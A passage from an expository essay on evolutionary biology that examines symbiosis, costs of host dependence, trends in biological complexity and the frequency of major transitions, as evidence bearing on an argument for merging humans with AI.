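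The test has limits. Living protists are not the ancestors of animals and plants, and some may have gained parts since the lineages split. Counting visible structures also leaves out molecules, and a skin cell with few organelles still carries the animal's whole genome. The comparison also doesn't show what caused the difference. McShea suggests that natural selection removes parts that use energy and no longer do anything useful.

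Duéñez-Guzmán, Sadedin and colleagues (2024), in *A social path to human-like artificial intelligence*, mention a second possible advantage, that simpler units are easier to control. The two explanations could both be right. Worker ants might lose their ovaries to save energy, and also as a form of control, since a worker that lays eggs may reduce the colony's output.

The drain affects only the parts. A mammal has hundreds of cell types, whereas a sponge has about six, so a body can become more complex as its cells become simpler. McShea thinks the same applies at other levels, citing the genes that mitochondria lost and insect workers without ovaries. He doubts that a drain has occurred in human societies.

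### Cancer, selfish genes and laying workers

Integration is rarely complete. About one person in five develops cancer, in which some cells multiply at the body's expense. Almost all cancerous cell lines die with the patient, but a few have survived by spreading to other hosts. One cancer in dogs spreads during mating, and its cells, which descend from a single dog, have outlived that dog by several thousand years. They have regained a kind of independent reproduction, though as parasites they still need a living dog.

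Genes on chromosomes can also multiply at the expense of the rest. In a strong case of meiotic drive, the *t* haplotype, a stretch of DNA in house mice, passes to 90% or more of a male carrier's young. Nearly half of human DNA consists of transposable elements, which can copy or move themselves within the genome, and their remains. In bacteria, many plasmids, which are small loops of DNA that replicate separately from the chromosome, carry genes for both a poison and its antidote. The antidote breaks down faster, so a daughter cell that doesn't inherit the plasmid dies of the poison, even if the plasmid does nothing else for the cell.

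Inherited symbionts have similar opportunities. A bacterium that divides faster than the others in an insect and makes less food for the host can leave a larger share of the bacteria passed to the insect's young. But insects that carry only such bacteria will have fewer young, which limits how far the trait can spread. Males rarely pass on symbionts, and some strains of the bacterium *Wolbachia* cause their hosts to produce more daughters at the expense of sons.

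The biologist Francis Ratnieks predicted in 1988 that insect workers would evolve to police each other where queens mate with many males, as honeybee queens do, because of how the workers are related. In a honeybee colony with a queen, workers lay about 7% of the eggs that could become males, but because of policing, only about one adult male in a thousand is a worker's son.

In 2006 Tom Wenseleers and Ratnieks compared the honeybee with nine species of wasp. Workers were less likely to lay in species where policing removed more of their eggs. They were also less likely to lay in species where workers were less closely related, the opposite of what we would expect if kinship alone restrained them. In colonies that had lost their queen, workers laid less in species where they were more closely related. This suggests that much of the workers' sterility in a normal colony is a response to policing.

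### Do symbionts do better inside a host?

To find out whether a symbiont gains from joining a host, researchers need to measure how well it reproduces with and without one. Garcia and Gerardo (2014), in *The symbiont side of symbiosis*, found that biologists often made this comparison for hosts but rarely for symbionts. Many had assumed that a host gives its symbionts food and protects them from predators and competitors.

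Each of these assumptions has exceptions. Immune systems kill microbes much as predators do, and several strains of symbiont often compete inside one host. Food from the host also may not help a symbiont reproduce. Rhizobia, bacteria that live in the roots of peas and beans, can make certain amino acids when they live freely, but inside the plant they largely stop and depend on the plant's supply.

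The clearest gain Garcia and Gerardo report is for the luminous bacterium *Vibrio fischeri*, which lives in the bobtail squid. Researchers compared strains that are common in wild squid with rare ones. Both grew equally well in squid and in filtered seawater, but the common strains declined in unfiltered seawater, which contained other organisms, probably because of predators or competitors. A squid expels about 95% of its bacteria into the sea every day, and *V. fischeri* is more abundant in waters where squid live.

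*Leaffooted bugs enrich local soil with their horizontally acquired symbiont*, published in June 2026, reports a similar benefit on land. Free-living *Caballeronia* bacteria increased where their insect host was present. Both symbionts can leave their hosts and live outside them, which mitochondria and *Buchnera* cannot do.

A study of algae inside a single-celled, animal-like organism gave the opposite result. *Paramecium bursaria* can hold about 700 *Chlorella* algae (Asari and Kodama, 2026, *Mitochondrial density and cell area changes in the ciliate Paramecium bursaria*). The algae provide sugar and oxygen, and the host provides nitrogen. Either partner can live alone, so Lowe, Minter and colleagues (2016, *Shining a Light on Exploitative Host Control in a Photosynthetic Endosymbiosis*) grew them separately and together at several light levels.

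The hosts benefited from their algae when light was plentiful. At the highest light level, hosts with algae grew about five times as fast as hosts without them when bacterial food was scarce, and about twice as fast when it was abundant. In the dark, the algae were a burden, and the populations of hosts that carried them shrank.

The algae did not benefit from living inside hosts in any condition that Lowe and colleagues tested. When the algae grew alone, more light produced more algae, but inside hosts their numbers peaked in dim light and were lowest in the brightest light, where the hosts benefited most. The algae inside hosts also used light less efficiently, which the researchers interpret as a sign that the hosts restricted the algae's nitrogen. Some algae escaped and lived freely beside the hosts in dim light, but none did so in bright light.

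*The role of exploitation in the establishment of mutualistic microbial symbioses* estimates that the algae release 57% of their captured carbon to the host. The host also digests some of its algae continuously, even in the light and when it has other food, and it digests more when it is starving or in the dark, according to *The closed nutrient recycling system in the Paramecium-Chlorella photosymbiosis contributes to survival*.

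Asari and Kodama nevertheless describe the relationship as a mutualism, in which both sides benefit. The disagreement depends partly on what the free algae would face in nature. Lowe and colleagues grew them without predators or parasites, and they accept that either might make living inside a host more beneficial. Such conditions mattered in the squid experiment, where living in a squid was an advantage only when the seawater contained other organisms.

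Hoang, Salguero-Gómez and colleagues (2024), in *The impacts of host association and perturbation on symbiont fitness*, pooled 20 estimates from the 11 studies they found that compared symbionts with and without a host. The symbionts were all ones thought to help their hosts. On average, living with a host made no significant difference to the symbionts' fitness (p = 0.531). The estimates were few and varied widely, so they cannot rule out gains in some species and losses in others, but they offer little support for the general assumption that symbionts benefit.

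In 2017, Patrick Keeling and John McCutcheon argued more broadly that biologists should stop assuming by default that these partnerships benefit both sides, and that hosts often use their symbionts as a resource. Richards and Moran (2024), in *Symbiosis*, similarly write that even in long-established partnerships, each species tends to evolve in ways that harm the other.

A recent model suggests that the exploitation often runs the other way. Lynch, Joshi and González-Casanova (2026), in *Coevolution of Codependent Hosts and Symbionts*, consider partners that can no longer live apart. In the model, the symbiont has a trait s, which is positive if it provides for the host at its own expense and negative if it takes resources from the host. The host has a trait h, which is positive if it extracts resources from the symbiont. Their fitnesses are

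host fitness = e^(αs + δh)

symbiont fitness = e^(−βs − εh),

where α, β, δ and ε are positive numbers that set the strength of each effect. All the symbionts in one host face the same value of h, so the host's behaviour has no influence on which of them multiplies fastest. Competition inside the host depends only on β, and it always favours a lower s, meaning a more selfish symbiont. Competition among hosts favours a higher s, because hosts with helpful symbionts leave more offspring.

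In simulations, the selfish symbionts usually won. They did best when each host held many symbionts, when symbionts could move between hosts, and when the host population was small. The host also evolved to extract more from its symbionts, but this often led to a stalemate that left it no better off than at the start. Symbionts could evolve to help the host if they passed only from parent to offspring, and even then only if the host population was large enough.

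These results mean that a stable union is poor evidence that either side benefits. They do not contradict those of Lowe and colleagues, whose algae could still live alone. The model starts from partners that already depend on each other and leaves out the possibility that together they could live somewhere neither could live before.

### What dependence costs the host

Hosts can come to depend on a symbiont for reasons that have little to do with what it first provided. When researchers remove *Buchnera* from female aphids with antibiotics, the aphids produce few or no young, even on a diet with all the nutrients they need. Bennett and Moran explain this as a kind of addiction. *Buchnera* was always present for 150 million years, so mutations that would harm an aphid only in its absence could accumulate. Hosts can come to depend in this way even on a harmful microbe, if it is always present.

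This dependence brings other weaknesses. Aphids have lost many of the genes other insects use to fight bacteria, possibly because those defences would also have attacked their symbionts, and this leaves them vulnerable to some infections. Insect symbionts often die at temperatures their hosts could survive. This limits where carpenter ants, for example, can live. When hosts feed for many generations on a plant rich in some nutrient, their symbionts may lose the genes for making it, and the insects then cannot return to a diet low in that nutrient.

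Fisher, Henry and colleagues (2017), in *The evolution of host-symbiont dependence*, compared 106 partnerships between hosts and bacteria. Hosts suffered most from losing symbionts that provided nutrients and passed from parent to offspring. They also depended more on symbionts with smaller genomes. The comparison cannot show whether the dependence or the small genomes came first, but it fits Bennett and Moran's account, in which each side's losses make the other side's losses more likely.

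Some hosts have coped with a failing symbiont by acquiring another. The aphid *Cinara cedri* carries a second bacterium that makes some of the amino acids its *Buchnera* no longer can, but the second bacterium's genome has also begun to shrink. Bennett and Moran suggest that symbiont decline could drive some hosts to extinction, though they note that most of these partnerships are millions of years old and that the hosts have generally formed new species faster than existing ones have died out.

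Mitochondria have not burdened their hosts in this way. One reason is that the genes controlling their replication are now in the nucleus, where mutations that favour the mitochondria over the cell have little chance to spread. Another is that female animals screen out many harmful mitochondrial mutations as their eggs develop. On this account, mitochondria became reliably useful to the cell because they had lost control of their own reproduction.

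### What joining made possible

The gains to the whole have been enormous. In plants, the descendants of a captured bacterium carry out photosynthesis. A *Paramecium* with algae can survive long periods without food. Bacteria that supply missing nutrients allowed insects to live on plant sap, and these sap-feeders include more than 20,000 species of leafhopper, 8,000 of scale insect and 2,500 of cicada. But the moss bugs, which arose at about the same time and also depend on a symbiont, have only about 24 species, apparently because they feed on certain mosses and never spread to the plants that came to dominate the land.

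Parts have shared in some of this success. A host can shelter a microbe from predators, as the squid does, and carry it to places it could not reach alone. Almost every animal, plant and fungus contains mitochondria, often hundreds or thousands in a cell, so the ancestor of mitochondria now has vast numbers of descendants. Most of the mitochondria in a human body die with it, and normally only those in a woman's eggs pass to the next generation, but this is enough to keep the lineage going.

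The success of mitochondria shows that a part can flourish after losing its independence. It is less clear that their ancestor's lineage did better by joining a larger individual than it would have done alone. *Pelagibacter* and its close relatives stayed free-living, and they make up roughly a quarter of the microbial cells in the ocean.

Counting only the surviving bacteria also exaggerates the benefits of joining a host. It leaves out bacteria whose hosts died out and bacteria that a newer symbiont replaced, because they left no descendants for biologists to count.

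### Reproductive success, autonomy and welfare

A part that joins a larger individual can gain or lose fitness, autonomy or welfare. Fitness, or reproductive success, is how many descendants or copies a part leaves. Autonomy, in the biological sense, is its ability to survive and reproduce outside the collective. Welfare is how well a life goes for the one who lives it. A part can do well on one measure and badly on another, so evidence about its fitness doesn't show whether it gained autonomy or welfare.

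Mitochondria have left a huge number of copies but have no autonomy. The algae in *Paramecium* have kept their autonomy, although in the laboratory they multiply less inside a host than outside. The dog cancer has gained both descendants and some independence from the body it came from, but it harms every dog that carries it.

Garcia and Gerardo use cattle to show that large numbers do not always mean a benefit. Ranching has multiplied cattle, but people slaughter most of them before they can breed, so the slaughtered animals gain no fitness from it. That is true of those animals, but the cattle lineage has left far more descendants than it would have without farmers. The example is more useful for separating fitness from welfare, because cattle can suffer, and a rise in their numbers does not improve life in a crowded feedlot.

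Genes, bacteria and single skin cells have no nervous system, and biologists have found nothing to suggest that they feel anything or that their existence can go well or badly for them. The ancestor of mitochondria became less autonomous when it lost genes, and its descendants multiplied, but as far as anyone knows neither change was good or bad for any of them. Someone who says mitochondria gained from the merger is therefore pointing to an increase in copies, and needs a further argument to show that such a gain would be good for a human being.

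Insect workers are a harder case, because scientists disagree about whether insects can feel. If they can, life in a colony might be better or worse for a worker than a solitary life, but counting eggs cannot show which, because a worker need not suffer from being sterile or enjoy being fertile.

People can still take what genes, cells and bacteria lost as a warning about what dependence does to a part. Those losses do not show that it is acceptable for people to lose as much, since people have welfare and can object. Consent requires some understanding of what one is agreeing to and the ability to refuse. The bacteria that became mitochondria had neither, so the origin of mitochondria sets no precedent for merging people with AI, with or without their agreement.

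## Does the history of life show a trend towards greater complexity?

The evolutionary argument for merger begins with the claim that life has moved towards larger and more complex individuals. Nobody disputes that the maximum number of nested levels of organisation has risen. Biologists disagree about whether undirected change, Szathmáry's null hypothesis, is enough to explain the rise.

### The deepest nesting

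McShea's *The hierarchical structure of organisms* (2001) measures the rise on a single scale that counts layers of nesting. A bacterium has one level, a complex cell two, a many-celled organism three, and a colony of many-celled organisms four. Smaller steps between the levels record how far the parts at the top level have become one individual, so coral colonies rank below the more specialised colonies of bryozoans.

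In a later paper, *Three Trends in the History of Life* (2015), McShea gives rough dates for the first highly integrated organism at each level. Bacteria appeared about 3.5 billion years ago, complex cells about 2 billion, many-celled individuals about 600 million, and colonies about 480 million. Less integrated forms can be older. For example, some simple many-celled algae lived more than a billion years ago.

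The wait for a new level therefore shrank from about 1.5 billion years to 1.4 billion and then to 120 million, which looks like acceleration. But on this scale nothing has reached a fifth level in the 480 million years since. Insect colonies came later than bryozoans, but they too are at level four. McShea and Mark Changizi discussed both patterns in *Three puzzles in hierarchical evolution* (2003) and suggested that the trend may have slowed or even stopped. Gaps in the fossil record could also distort the timing. Anyone who uses the shrinking waits to predict that a new level will arrive soon has to explain why none has appeared for so long.

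McShea compares nesting to packing eggs into cartons and cartons into boxes. He does not mean that organisms with more levels are better adapted or more sophisticated.

### Four kinds of complexity

Nesting is only one thing that people mean by "complexity". McShea (1996), in *Metazoan Complexity and Evolution*, distinguished four:

- the number of different parts at one scale, such as types of cell
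- the number of different interactions among parts, such as those that shape an embryo
- the number of levels of parts within wholes
- the number of levels in a chain of causes, as in an army, where general orders lead to more specific ones further down

An animal can have many kinds of part and few kinds of interaction, or the reverse, and McShea could not see how to combine the four senses of complexity into a useful overall figure. He knew of no reliable evidence that humans are especially complex in any of them, though he would have been surprised if the human brain were not. The amount of DNA does not settle the matter either, since the South American lungfish's genome is about thirty times as large as the human one.

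These definitions ignore what the parts do, so a wrecked car can be as complex as a working one. Many people find that perverse. McShea replies that biologists often don't know whether a feature has a function, and that a measure of complexity must allow for humans not ranking near the top. If researchers choose a measure because humans score well on it, they will find a trend that leads to humans whatever happened.

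The best-known figures for parts come from James Valentine and colleagues, who counted the cell types of living animals and plotted them against the date when each animal's body plan first appeared. The highest count rises over the past 540 million years, from sponges to humans. But McShea pointed out that researchers have studied vertebrates, especially humans, much more closely than other animals, so they have probably distinguished vertebrate cell types more finely. He also pointed out that we can't tell from living species whether some groups once had more cell types than they have now. The data fit a steady rise, but also an early burst with little change afterwards.

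### The maximum, the average and the typical case

A trend in complexity can concern the most complex organism alive (the maximum), the average over all organisms, or the most common kind of organism. One of these can change without the others. When the first multicellular organism appeared, the maximum rose by a level, but the average hardly changed and the most common kind of organism was still a bacterium.

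Much of the disagreement comes from confusing a rise in maximum complexity with a general tendency for lineages to become more complex. Miconi (2008), in *Evolution and Complexity*, discusses the "arrow of complexity" hypothesis, which holds that the most complex products of evolution tend to become more complex with time. The researcher who proposed the hypothesis listed Maynard Smith and Szathmáry, McShea, and the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould as people who reject it. Miconi replies that none of them denies that the maximum has risen. They doubt that a general tendency among lineages caused the rise.

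Maynard Smith and Szathmáry denied that there was a law of increasing complexity, so a writer who cites the major transitions as proof of one contradicts their view. In their 1995 book they wrote that the increase in complexity had been "neither universal nor inevitable", and that bacteria today are probably no more complex than bacteria two billion years ago. In an article the same year they wrote, "There is no theoretical reason to expect evolutionary lineages to increase in complexity", and added that there was no empirical evidence that lineages do so. They claimed only that some lineages had become more complex, possibly through a series of major transitions.

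McShea thought even their weaker claim was too vague, because the only consistent standard of complexity he could find in their list was closeness to humans.

The typical case also depends on what one counts. Bacteria and archaea far outnumber all other organisms. More than 80% of named animal species are arthropods, the group that includes insects, spiders and crabs. In 2018 Yinon Bar-On, Rob Phillips and Ron Milo estimated that plants hold roughly four-fifths of the carbon in living things, and bacteria most of the rest. Most living matter is therefore in many-celled bodies, even though most organisms are single cells.

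### Gould's wall

Gould gave the best-known account of how complexity could rise without any tendency to do so, in *The Evolution of Life on the Earth* (1994) and at greater length in his book *Full House* (1996). He argued that, for reasons of chemistry, life had to begin close to the simplest form that could live at all. On a graph with complexity increasing to the right, this lower limit is a "left wall". Life had little room to become simpler than the first cells, but plenty to become more complex. As lineages multiplied and varied, a few happened to become more complex, which raised both the maximum and the average. Bacteria stayed about as simple as they had begun and grew more numerous.

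Gould accepted that more complex creatures appeared over time. He denied that this was the main result of evolution, because natural selection adapts organisms to local conditions, which a simpler body may suit as well as a more complex one. Parasites, for example, often lose organs their free-living ancestors had. He even guessed that lineages might have a slight bias towards simplicity.

He also objected to the familiar sequence from bacterium to jellyfish, trilobite, fish, dinosaur and human. It lists whatever seemed most complex at each date. Most of these organisms are not ancestors of the next in line, so the sequence does not show any lineage becoming more complex.

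Gould thought some increase in maximum complexity was nearly certain. If life started again from the same point, he expected complex organisms to appear almost always, but they would differ each time and would hardly ever include self-conscious creatures. His explanation therefore gives reason to expect that some lineage will become more complex, but no reason to expect it of any particular lineage, including ours.

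Gould's evidence that bacteria dominate life is uneven. Their numbers and the variety of places they live support him. He also suggested, from a rough calculation by the physicist Thomas Gold, that underground bacteria might outweigh all other life, but later estimates don't support this. His argument about the wall of minimum complexity doesn't depend on that claim.

### How a rise happens without a bias

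McShea calls a trend towards complexity passive if it arises because lineages spread away from a lower limit on complexity, with no general bias towards increase. He calls it driven if increases outnumber decreases across lineages.

Suppose a thousand lineages start at the lowest possible level of complexity. Each takes 100 steps, moving up or down one level with equal chance, except that a lineage at the lowest level can only move up. Gould used a similar example of a drunkard staggering at random beside a wall. After 100 steps, the average lineage is about 8 levels above the start, but the most common height is only 2 levels, and 38% of lineages are within four levels of where they began. The average keeps rising with further steps, but more and more slowly, and doubling it takes four times as many steps.

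The maximum rises much faster than the average. The highest of the thousand lineages will usually be more than 30 levels up, though it had the same chances as all the others. Someone who picked it out because it had risen, and traced its history alone, would find about two steps up for every step down, and might well conclude, wrongly, that something had pushed it upwards.

The result is very different when 80% of steps go up:

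| Chance that a step goes up | Average height after 100 steps | Lineages within four levels of the floor |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 8 | 38% |
| 55% | 14 | about 13% |
| 80% | 60 | practically none |

If 80% of steps are upward, even the lowest of a thousand lineages will usually be at least 30 levels above the floor. Bacteria are still abundant, which does not fit such a strong bias. A weak bias is much harder to rule out. If 55% of steps are upward, roughly one lineage in eight is still close to the floor, so the survival of simple organisms does not prove that a trend is passive.

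The example leaves out extinction and the splitting of lineages, and real steps vary in size and frequency. "Equal chance" does not mean that the changes have no cause. Natural selection could cause every step, and the trend would still be passive if selection favoured simpler forms as often as more complex ones.

### Three tests

McShea described three ways to tell the two kinds of trend apart in real groups of organisms.

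The easiest way to test whether a trend towards complexity is driven or passive is to look at the minimum complexity in a group. If the simplest members become more complex while the group is growing more diverse, the trend is probably driven. If the minimum doesn't change, the trend could be passive, or driven by a weak bias.

A more direct test compares ancestors with their descendants in lineages well above the minimum complexity, which could become either simpler or more complex. Increases in complexity should outnumber decreases if the trend is driven, and be about as common as decreases if it is passive.

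McShea added a test of skew in 1994. A distribution is skewed if it has a longer tail on one side, and most groups that have spread away from a floor have a long upper tail. The researcher takes several subgroups from that tail and checks whether each is skewed in the same way. They should be if a bias acts on every lineage, but not if the floor alone skewed the whole group, because these subgroups are far above it. The test needs only living species, so it is useful where fossils are poor.

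For vertebrae, the evidence points to a passive trend. McShea measured how much the bones differ along the spine. They are fairly similar in most fish but vary a good deal in mammals, so the maximum variation and almost certainly the average have risen. But the minimum stayed roughly at the level of fish, and when he compared ancestors with descendants, he found no bias in either direction.

Studies of arthropod limbs produced a different result. In 1974 John Cisne showed that the number of different types of leg in free-living aquatic arthropods rose over roughly the first half of the past 540 million years and then levelled off. The minimum also rose for a while, which suggests a driven trend. In 2008 Sarah Adamowicz, Andy Purvis and Matthew Wills found stronger evidence in crustaceans, the group that includes crabs and shrimps. They paired ancient groups with related modern ones, and in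 10 or 11 of the 12 pairs, depending on the measure, the modern group had more specialised limbs. Such a lopsided result would be rare if increases and decreases were equally likely.

The evidence from ammonoids, extinct relatives of squid with coiled shells, is less clear. The lines where the internal walls of the shell met its outside became more intricate over the first half of the group's history, and then slightly simpler on average. The minimum complexity rose a little, but George Boyajian and Timothy Lutz judged the trend passive because of how the variation spread. Gould cited their work and McShea's study of vertebrae as the first two studies of the question, and said both showed no preference for complexity. He did not count Cisne's study of arthropods, which would have made the record look more mixed.

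People often treat body size and complexity as parts of one upward trend, though they are different things and size is easier to measure. John Alroy reported in 1998 that new species of North American fossil mammals were on average about 9% larger than older species in the same genus, as one would expect of a driven trend. In 2015 Noel Heim and colleagues found that the average volume of marine animals had grown about 150-fold since the Cambrian period, which began about 540 million years ago. The smallest animals had not become larger, but random spread could not explain the growth. Most of it occurred because groups that already had large bodies produced more new genera than groups with small ones. So an average can rise without a floor, because some groups diversify more than others, even if few lineages change at all.

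Over the whole history of life, body size is closely linked to the number of nested levels in an organism. In *Hierarchical Complexity And The Size Limits Of Life*, Heim, Payne and colleagues (2017) found that two jumps in complexity account for most of the growth in body size, while trends among organisms at the same level contributed less. Each new level raised the largest possible size more than the smallest. The transitions therefore had a large effect on later evolution, but this does not show that anything made them likely.

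### Testing the rise in nesting

The trend in nesting matters most for the argument about AI, but it is the hardest to test because there are too few major transitions for statistics. Marcot and McShea (2007), in *Increasing hierarchical complexity throughout the history of life*, avoided this problem by studying minor transitions, in which the top level of an organism becomes more or less of an individual. A colony becomes slightly more of an individual when its members begin to specialise, and less of one when they become more alike.

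They collected published family trees for groups that had gone through such changes, worked out where on each tree the changes had happened, and compared the rates of increase and decrease. In most of their analyses, they could not reject the hypothesis that the two rates were equal. In several groups, decreases were more likely. They concluded that there is no strong tendency for this kind of complexity to increase.

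This is the most direct evidence against a driven trend in nesting, but the failure to find a difference doesn't rule out a weak bias, especially where a tree contains few changes. The study also covers only small steps at an existing level. Someone could still hold that the rare jumps to a new level follow different rules, though only a handful of events could support that claim.

Evidence from colonies is similarly mixed. The first corals lived in colonies, and the share of coral genera that do so has since fallen. Early sponges were mostly solitary, but most modern species consist of repeated units. The average bryozoan colony has become more integrated.

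In 1996, McShea reviewed the studies of animals and found that most reported some increase in complexity. But he professed "an emphatic agnosticism" about whether complexity in general had increased. Researchers had often chosen groups in which they could already see a trend. Most had also measured a single structure, such as the spine, and assumed without testing that the rest of the body would show the same trend. The crustacean study has since strengthened the case for a driven trend in one large group, and Marcot and McShea's results have weakened the case for a driven trend in nesting.

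### Knoll and Bambach's six steps

Several biologists accept much of Gould's reasoning and still think that life's history has a direction. In 2000 the palaeontologists Andrew Knoll and Richard Bambach divided that history into six "megatrajectories": the path from life's origin to the last common ancestor of everything now alive, the diversification of bacteria and archaea, complex cells, many-celled organisms, life on land, and intelligence with technology. They argued that within each one, organisms spread out between a lower limit and an upper limit, a "right wall" to match Gould's left wall. A bacterium, for example, can evolve new chemistry, but its construction keeps it from becoming anything like a tree. Each new megatrajectory moved this upper limit.

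On this account, the range of ways in which organisms use their surroundings grows. Later steps in Knoll and Bambach's order depend on earlier ones, since many-celled animals could not have evolved before complex cells, or technology before animals. This is a real direction, and the left wall alone does not explain it. But an earlier step can be necessary for a later one without causing it. Complex cells needed bacteria to exist first, yet most lineages of bacteria have never become part of a complex cell.

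The scheme also includes stages that did not produce new kinds of individual. The origins of complex cells and many-celled organisms were evolutionary transitions in individuality, and the earliest stage presumably included others, such as the joining of genes in chromosomes. But plants and animals that moved onto land remained the same kind of individual. Milan Ćirković and Robert Bradbury later proposed a seventh megatrajectory, "postbiological" evolution, which would begin with AI at least as intelligent as humans. Even if it belongs in the series, it need not involve people and machines joining together, since the move to land is also in the series and produced no new kind of individual.

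### Dawkins on adaptation and evolvability

The biologist Richard Dawkins reviewed *Full House* in *Human chauvinism* (1997). He agreed with Gould that evolution does not aim at humans, but thought Gould had made progress easy to refute by defining it as a general rise in complexity. Dawkins preferred a definition based on adaptation, in which a lineage progresses if it accumulates features that work together to suit its way of life. Eyes, for example, improved through many small steps, each building on earlier ones. Arms races have a similar effect, as when faster predators lead to faster prey.

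Progress of this sort can be strong within a lineage for millions of years, but it doesn't require greater complexity. A tapeworm lineage that loses its gut, for example, can become better adapted to life inside another animal. This kind of progress also has no tendency to create new levels of organization.

Dawkins's other argument relates more closely to the major transitions. He suggested that some innovations improve evolvability, the capacity of a lineage to produce useful new variation. His candidates include chromosomes, sex, the complex cell, the many-celled body, and the division of the body into segments. Once segments exist, for instance, a mutation can add another one or alter one pair of limbs without reorganizing the whole animal. More evolvable lineages may produce more varied descendants, one of which may evolve the next innovation of this kind.

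If some innovations made lineages better able to evolve further, as Dawkins argued, the history of life is more cumulative than Gould allowed. But evolvability is hard to measure, and biologists usually identify the important innovations afterwards, from the success of the groups that had them. Segmentation counts as one of these innovations, although it created no new kind of individual. The argument could explain why a transition had large effects once it had occurred, but it does not show that another was likely to follow. Sterelny observes in *Dawkins Vs. Gould* that neither man thought anything had made humans inevitable, which is the point that matters most for anyone who puts people at the end of the series.

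### The zero-force law

McShea himself has proposed a tendency towards one kind of complexity. In a 2010 book, he and the philosopher Robert Brandon called it the zero-force evolutionary law. Identical parts will on average become different from one another unless something prevents it, because each accumulates its own accidental changes. Selection can also make parts differ when it acts on them separately. For example, two similar teeth in an ancestral jaw may both become better at their jobs, the front one at cutting and the back one at crushing. Because the teeth now differ more, the row is more complex in McShea and Brandon's terms.

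This complexity is the degree of difference among parts at one level. The law applies to cells in a body or members of a colony only after the body or colony exists, and it gives no reason for independent organisms to join. It can help to explain what happens after a collective forms. In McShea's account, a new level begins with many similar parts, which then differentiate, and the complexity drain follows.

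The tendency McShea and Brandon claim is also difficult to test against the fossil record, because selection can oppose it, so complexity might fall in a lineage while the tendency is still there. Okasha raises this as a problem for claims about direction in general. Someone who believes in an inherent tendency can explain any failure to rise by opposing forces, and someone who doubts it can explain any rise by constraints. He thinks a good theory of transitions might help by identifying the conditions that push organisms towards a transition. Laboratory work offers another way to test for the tendency. Fleming and McShea studied mutant fruit flies in 2013 and concluded that they suggest a strong drive towards complexity when selection does little to oppose it.

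### A law of increasing functional information

The most ambitious recent proposal covers much more than life. In October 2023 Michael Wong, Robert Hazen and colleagues, a group of scientists and philosophers, published *On the roles of function and selection in evolving systems* in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. They proposed that a system's functional information will increase if many different configurations of it undergo selection for one or more functions. Functional information is

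I = −log₂ F,

where F is the fraction of all possible configurations that perform a function at least as well as some chosen standard. Suppose that one in every 1,048,576 possible RNA strands of a certain length can grip a particular molecule firmly enough. Then F is 1/2²⁰, and the functional information is 20 bits. If the standard rises so that only half as many strands meet it, the figure becomes 21 bits.

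Wong and his co-authors use "selection" broadly. They count mere persistence as a function, so they intend the law to apply to minerals and to the elements that form in stars as well as to organisms. In 2024, Hazen and Wong applied it to minerals. They estimated the fraction of possible chemical formulas that occurred as minerals at each of nine stages of the Earth's history, and found that functional information rose from each stage to the next. They also concluded that the functional information of minerals has an upper limit.

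Meredith Root-Bernstein objected in the same journal in 2024 that evolution is neither driven by increasing information and complexity nor heading towards them. The value of I also depends on which function one chooses, and nobody can list all the possible configurations of a whole organism or say what fraction of them would work. Researchers can calculate I for short RNA strands and simple computer programs, but not for a bacterium, so they cannot yet check whether it has risen over the history of life.

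Even if the law is correct, functional information doesn't measure the number of parts or levels. A parasite that becomes better at living in its host could gain functional information while losing organs. The law also doesn't distinguish a new individual from an old one that does something better, and it applies to minerals, which don't reproduce.

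## Are major transitions common, inevitable or irreversible?

Even if evolution has no general bias towards complexity, particular transitions could be easy enough to happen repeatedly wherever conditions allow. They could also be hard to undo. Either would encourage someone who expects another transition soon. Biologists can investigate both by counting how often each transition has happened and how often it has reversed.

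### How many times each transition happened

Eukaryotes, the organisms built from complex cells, have become multicellular at least a dozen times and perhaps a hundred. *The evolution of multicellular complexity* lists 14 origins, but it cautiously counts only one for each large group, even where there were probably several. In *Diversity of 'simple' multicellular eukaryotes* (2023), Lamża identified 45 and thought the true total was likely close to a hundred. His count includes parasites that form multicellular reproductive structures inside a host's cells. *Ancient reproductive modes and criteria of multicellularity* adds several dozen origins among bacteria and archaea. The figures differ mostly because biologists define multicellular organisms differently.

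Bodies with specialised tissues, whose cells signal to one another, have evolved much less often. *1.63-billion-year-old multicellular eukaryotes from the Chuanlinggou Formation in North China* counts six or seven origins, all among eukaryotes. *The Evolution of Complex Multicellularity in Land Plants* gives a count of 11 under looser criteria, but lists only animals and plants as uncontroversial cases.

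Eusocial colonies, in which some members breed while others help raise the young, have evolved about fifteen times or more. In 2008 William Hughes and colleagues examined eight separate origins among ants, bees and wasps alone. The other origins are in termites, thrips, aphids, an Australian beetle, several sponge-dwelling shrimps and the mole-rats. Only about four lineages have evolved workers that are committed to the role for life: ants, termites, honeybees and their close relatives, and the hornets and yellowjackets.

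| Transition | Independent origins | Main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Simple many-celled organisms (eukaryotes only) | 14 to about 100 | What counts as many-celled |
| Complex many-celled organisms | 2 to 11, often 6 or 7 | How much specialisation to require |
| Eusocial colonies | About 15 or more | Whether to include aphids, thrips and other borderline cases |
| Colonies with lifelong workers | About 4 | How strictly to define a caste |
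| Complex cell | 1 | Whether other origins left no trace |

When a transition has happened many times, researchers can look for what the cases have in common. Hughes and colleagues found that in all eight lineages they studied, the ancestral queens had each mated with a single male, as one would expect from Hamilton's rule. But many solitary insects also mate only once, so single mating seems to make a colony possible but not likely.

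### Why a single origin settles so little

The origin of the complex cell is the favourite model for a human-AI merger and the major transition whose probability is hardest to estimate. We are made of complex cells, so we could only have evolved on a planet where they arose. Observers like us would find complex cells in their own past whether such cells arise on nearly every planet with life or on only one in a billion, so their origin on Earth is almost no evidence of how likely it was.

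If a transition apparently happened only once, that is some evidence that it was improbable, but there are other explanations. *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (Mills, Macalady and colleagues, 2024) discusses two. The first lineage to make a transition may prevent later ones by occupying the available niches or changing the environment. The origin of life may be an example, because photosynthesis eventually filled the air with oxygen and so destroyed the conditions in which life began. Or a transition may have happened several times, with all but one of the resulting lineages dying out without a trace.

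The palaeontologist Geerat Vermeij gave evidence for this last possibility in 2006. He looked at innovations that had evolved repeatedly in fairly recent times, such as a tooth-like spine on the shell that some marine snails use in hunting. Between 50% and 75% of the groups that had acquired such an innovation and had a fossil record contained five species or fewer. Small groups die out easily, so after a billion years an innovation that arose many times could look as if it had arisen once.

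An amoeba called *Paulinella* acquired photosynthetic bacteria about 90 to 140 million years ago, separately from the older lineage that includes land plants. Until biologists realised this, they had long thought that free-living bacteria gave rise to plastids only once. *Paulinella* has three known photosynthetic species, while the older lineage includes more than 500,000 species of land plant. Mills and colleagues point out that nobody would know about the *Paulinella* lineage if it had lived and died a billion years earlier.

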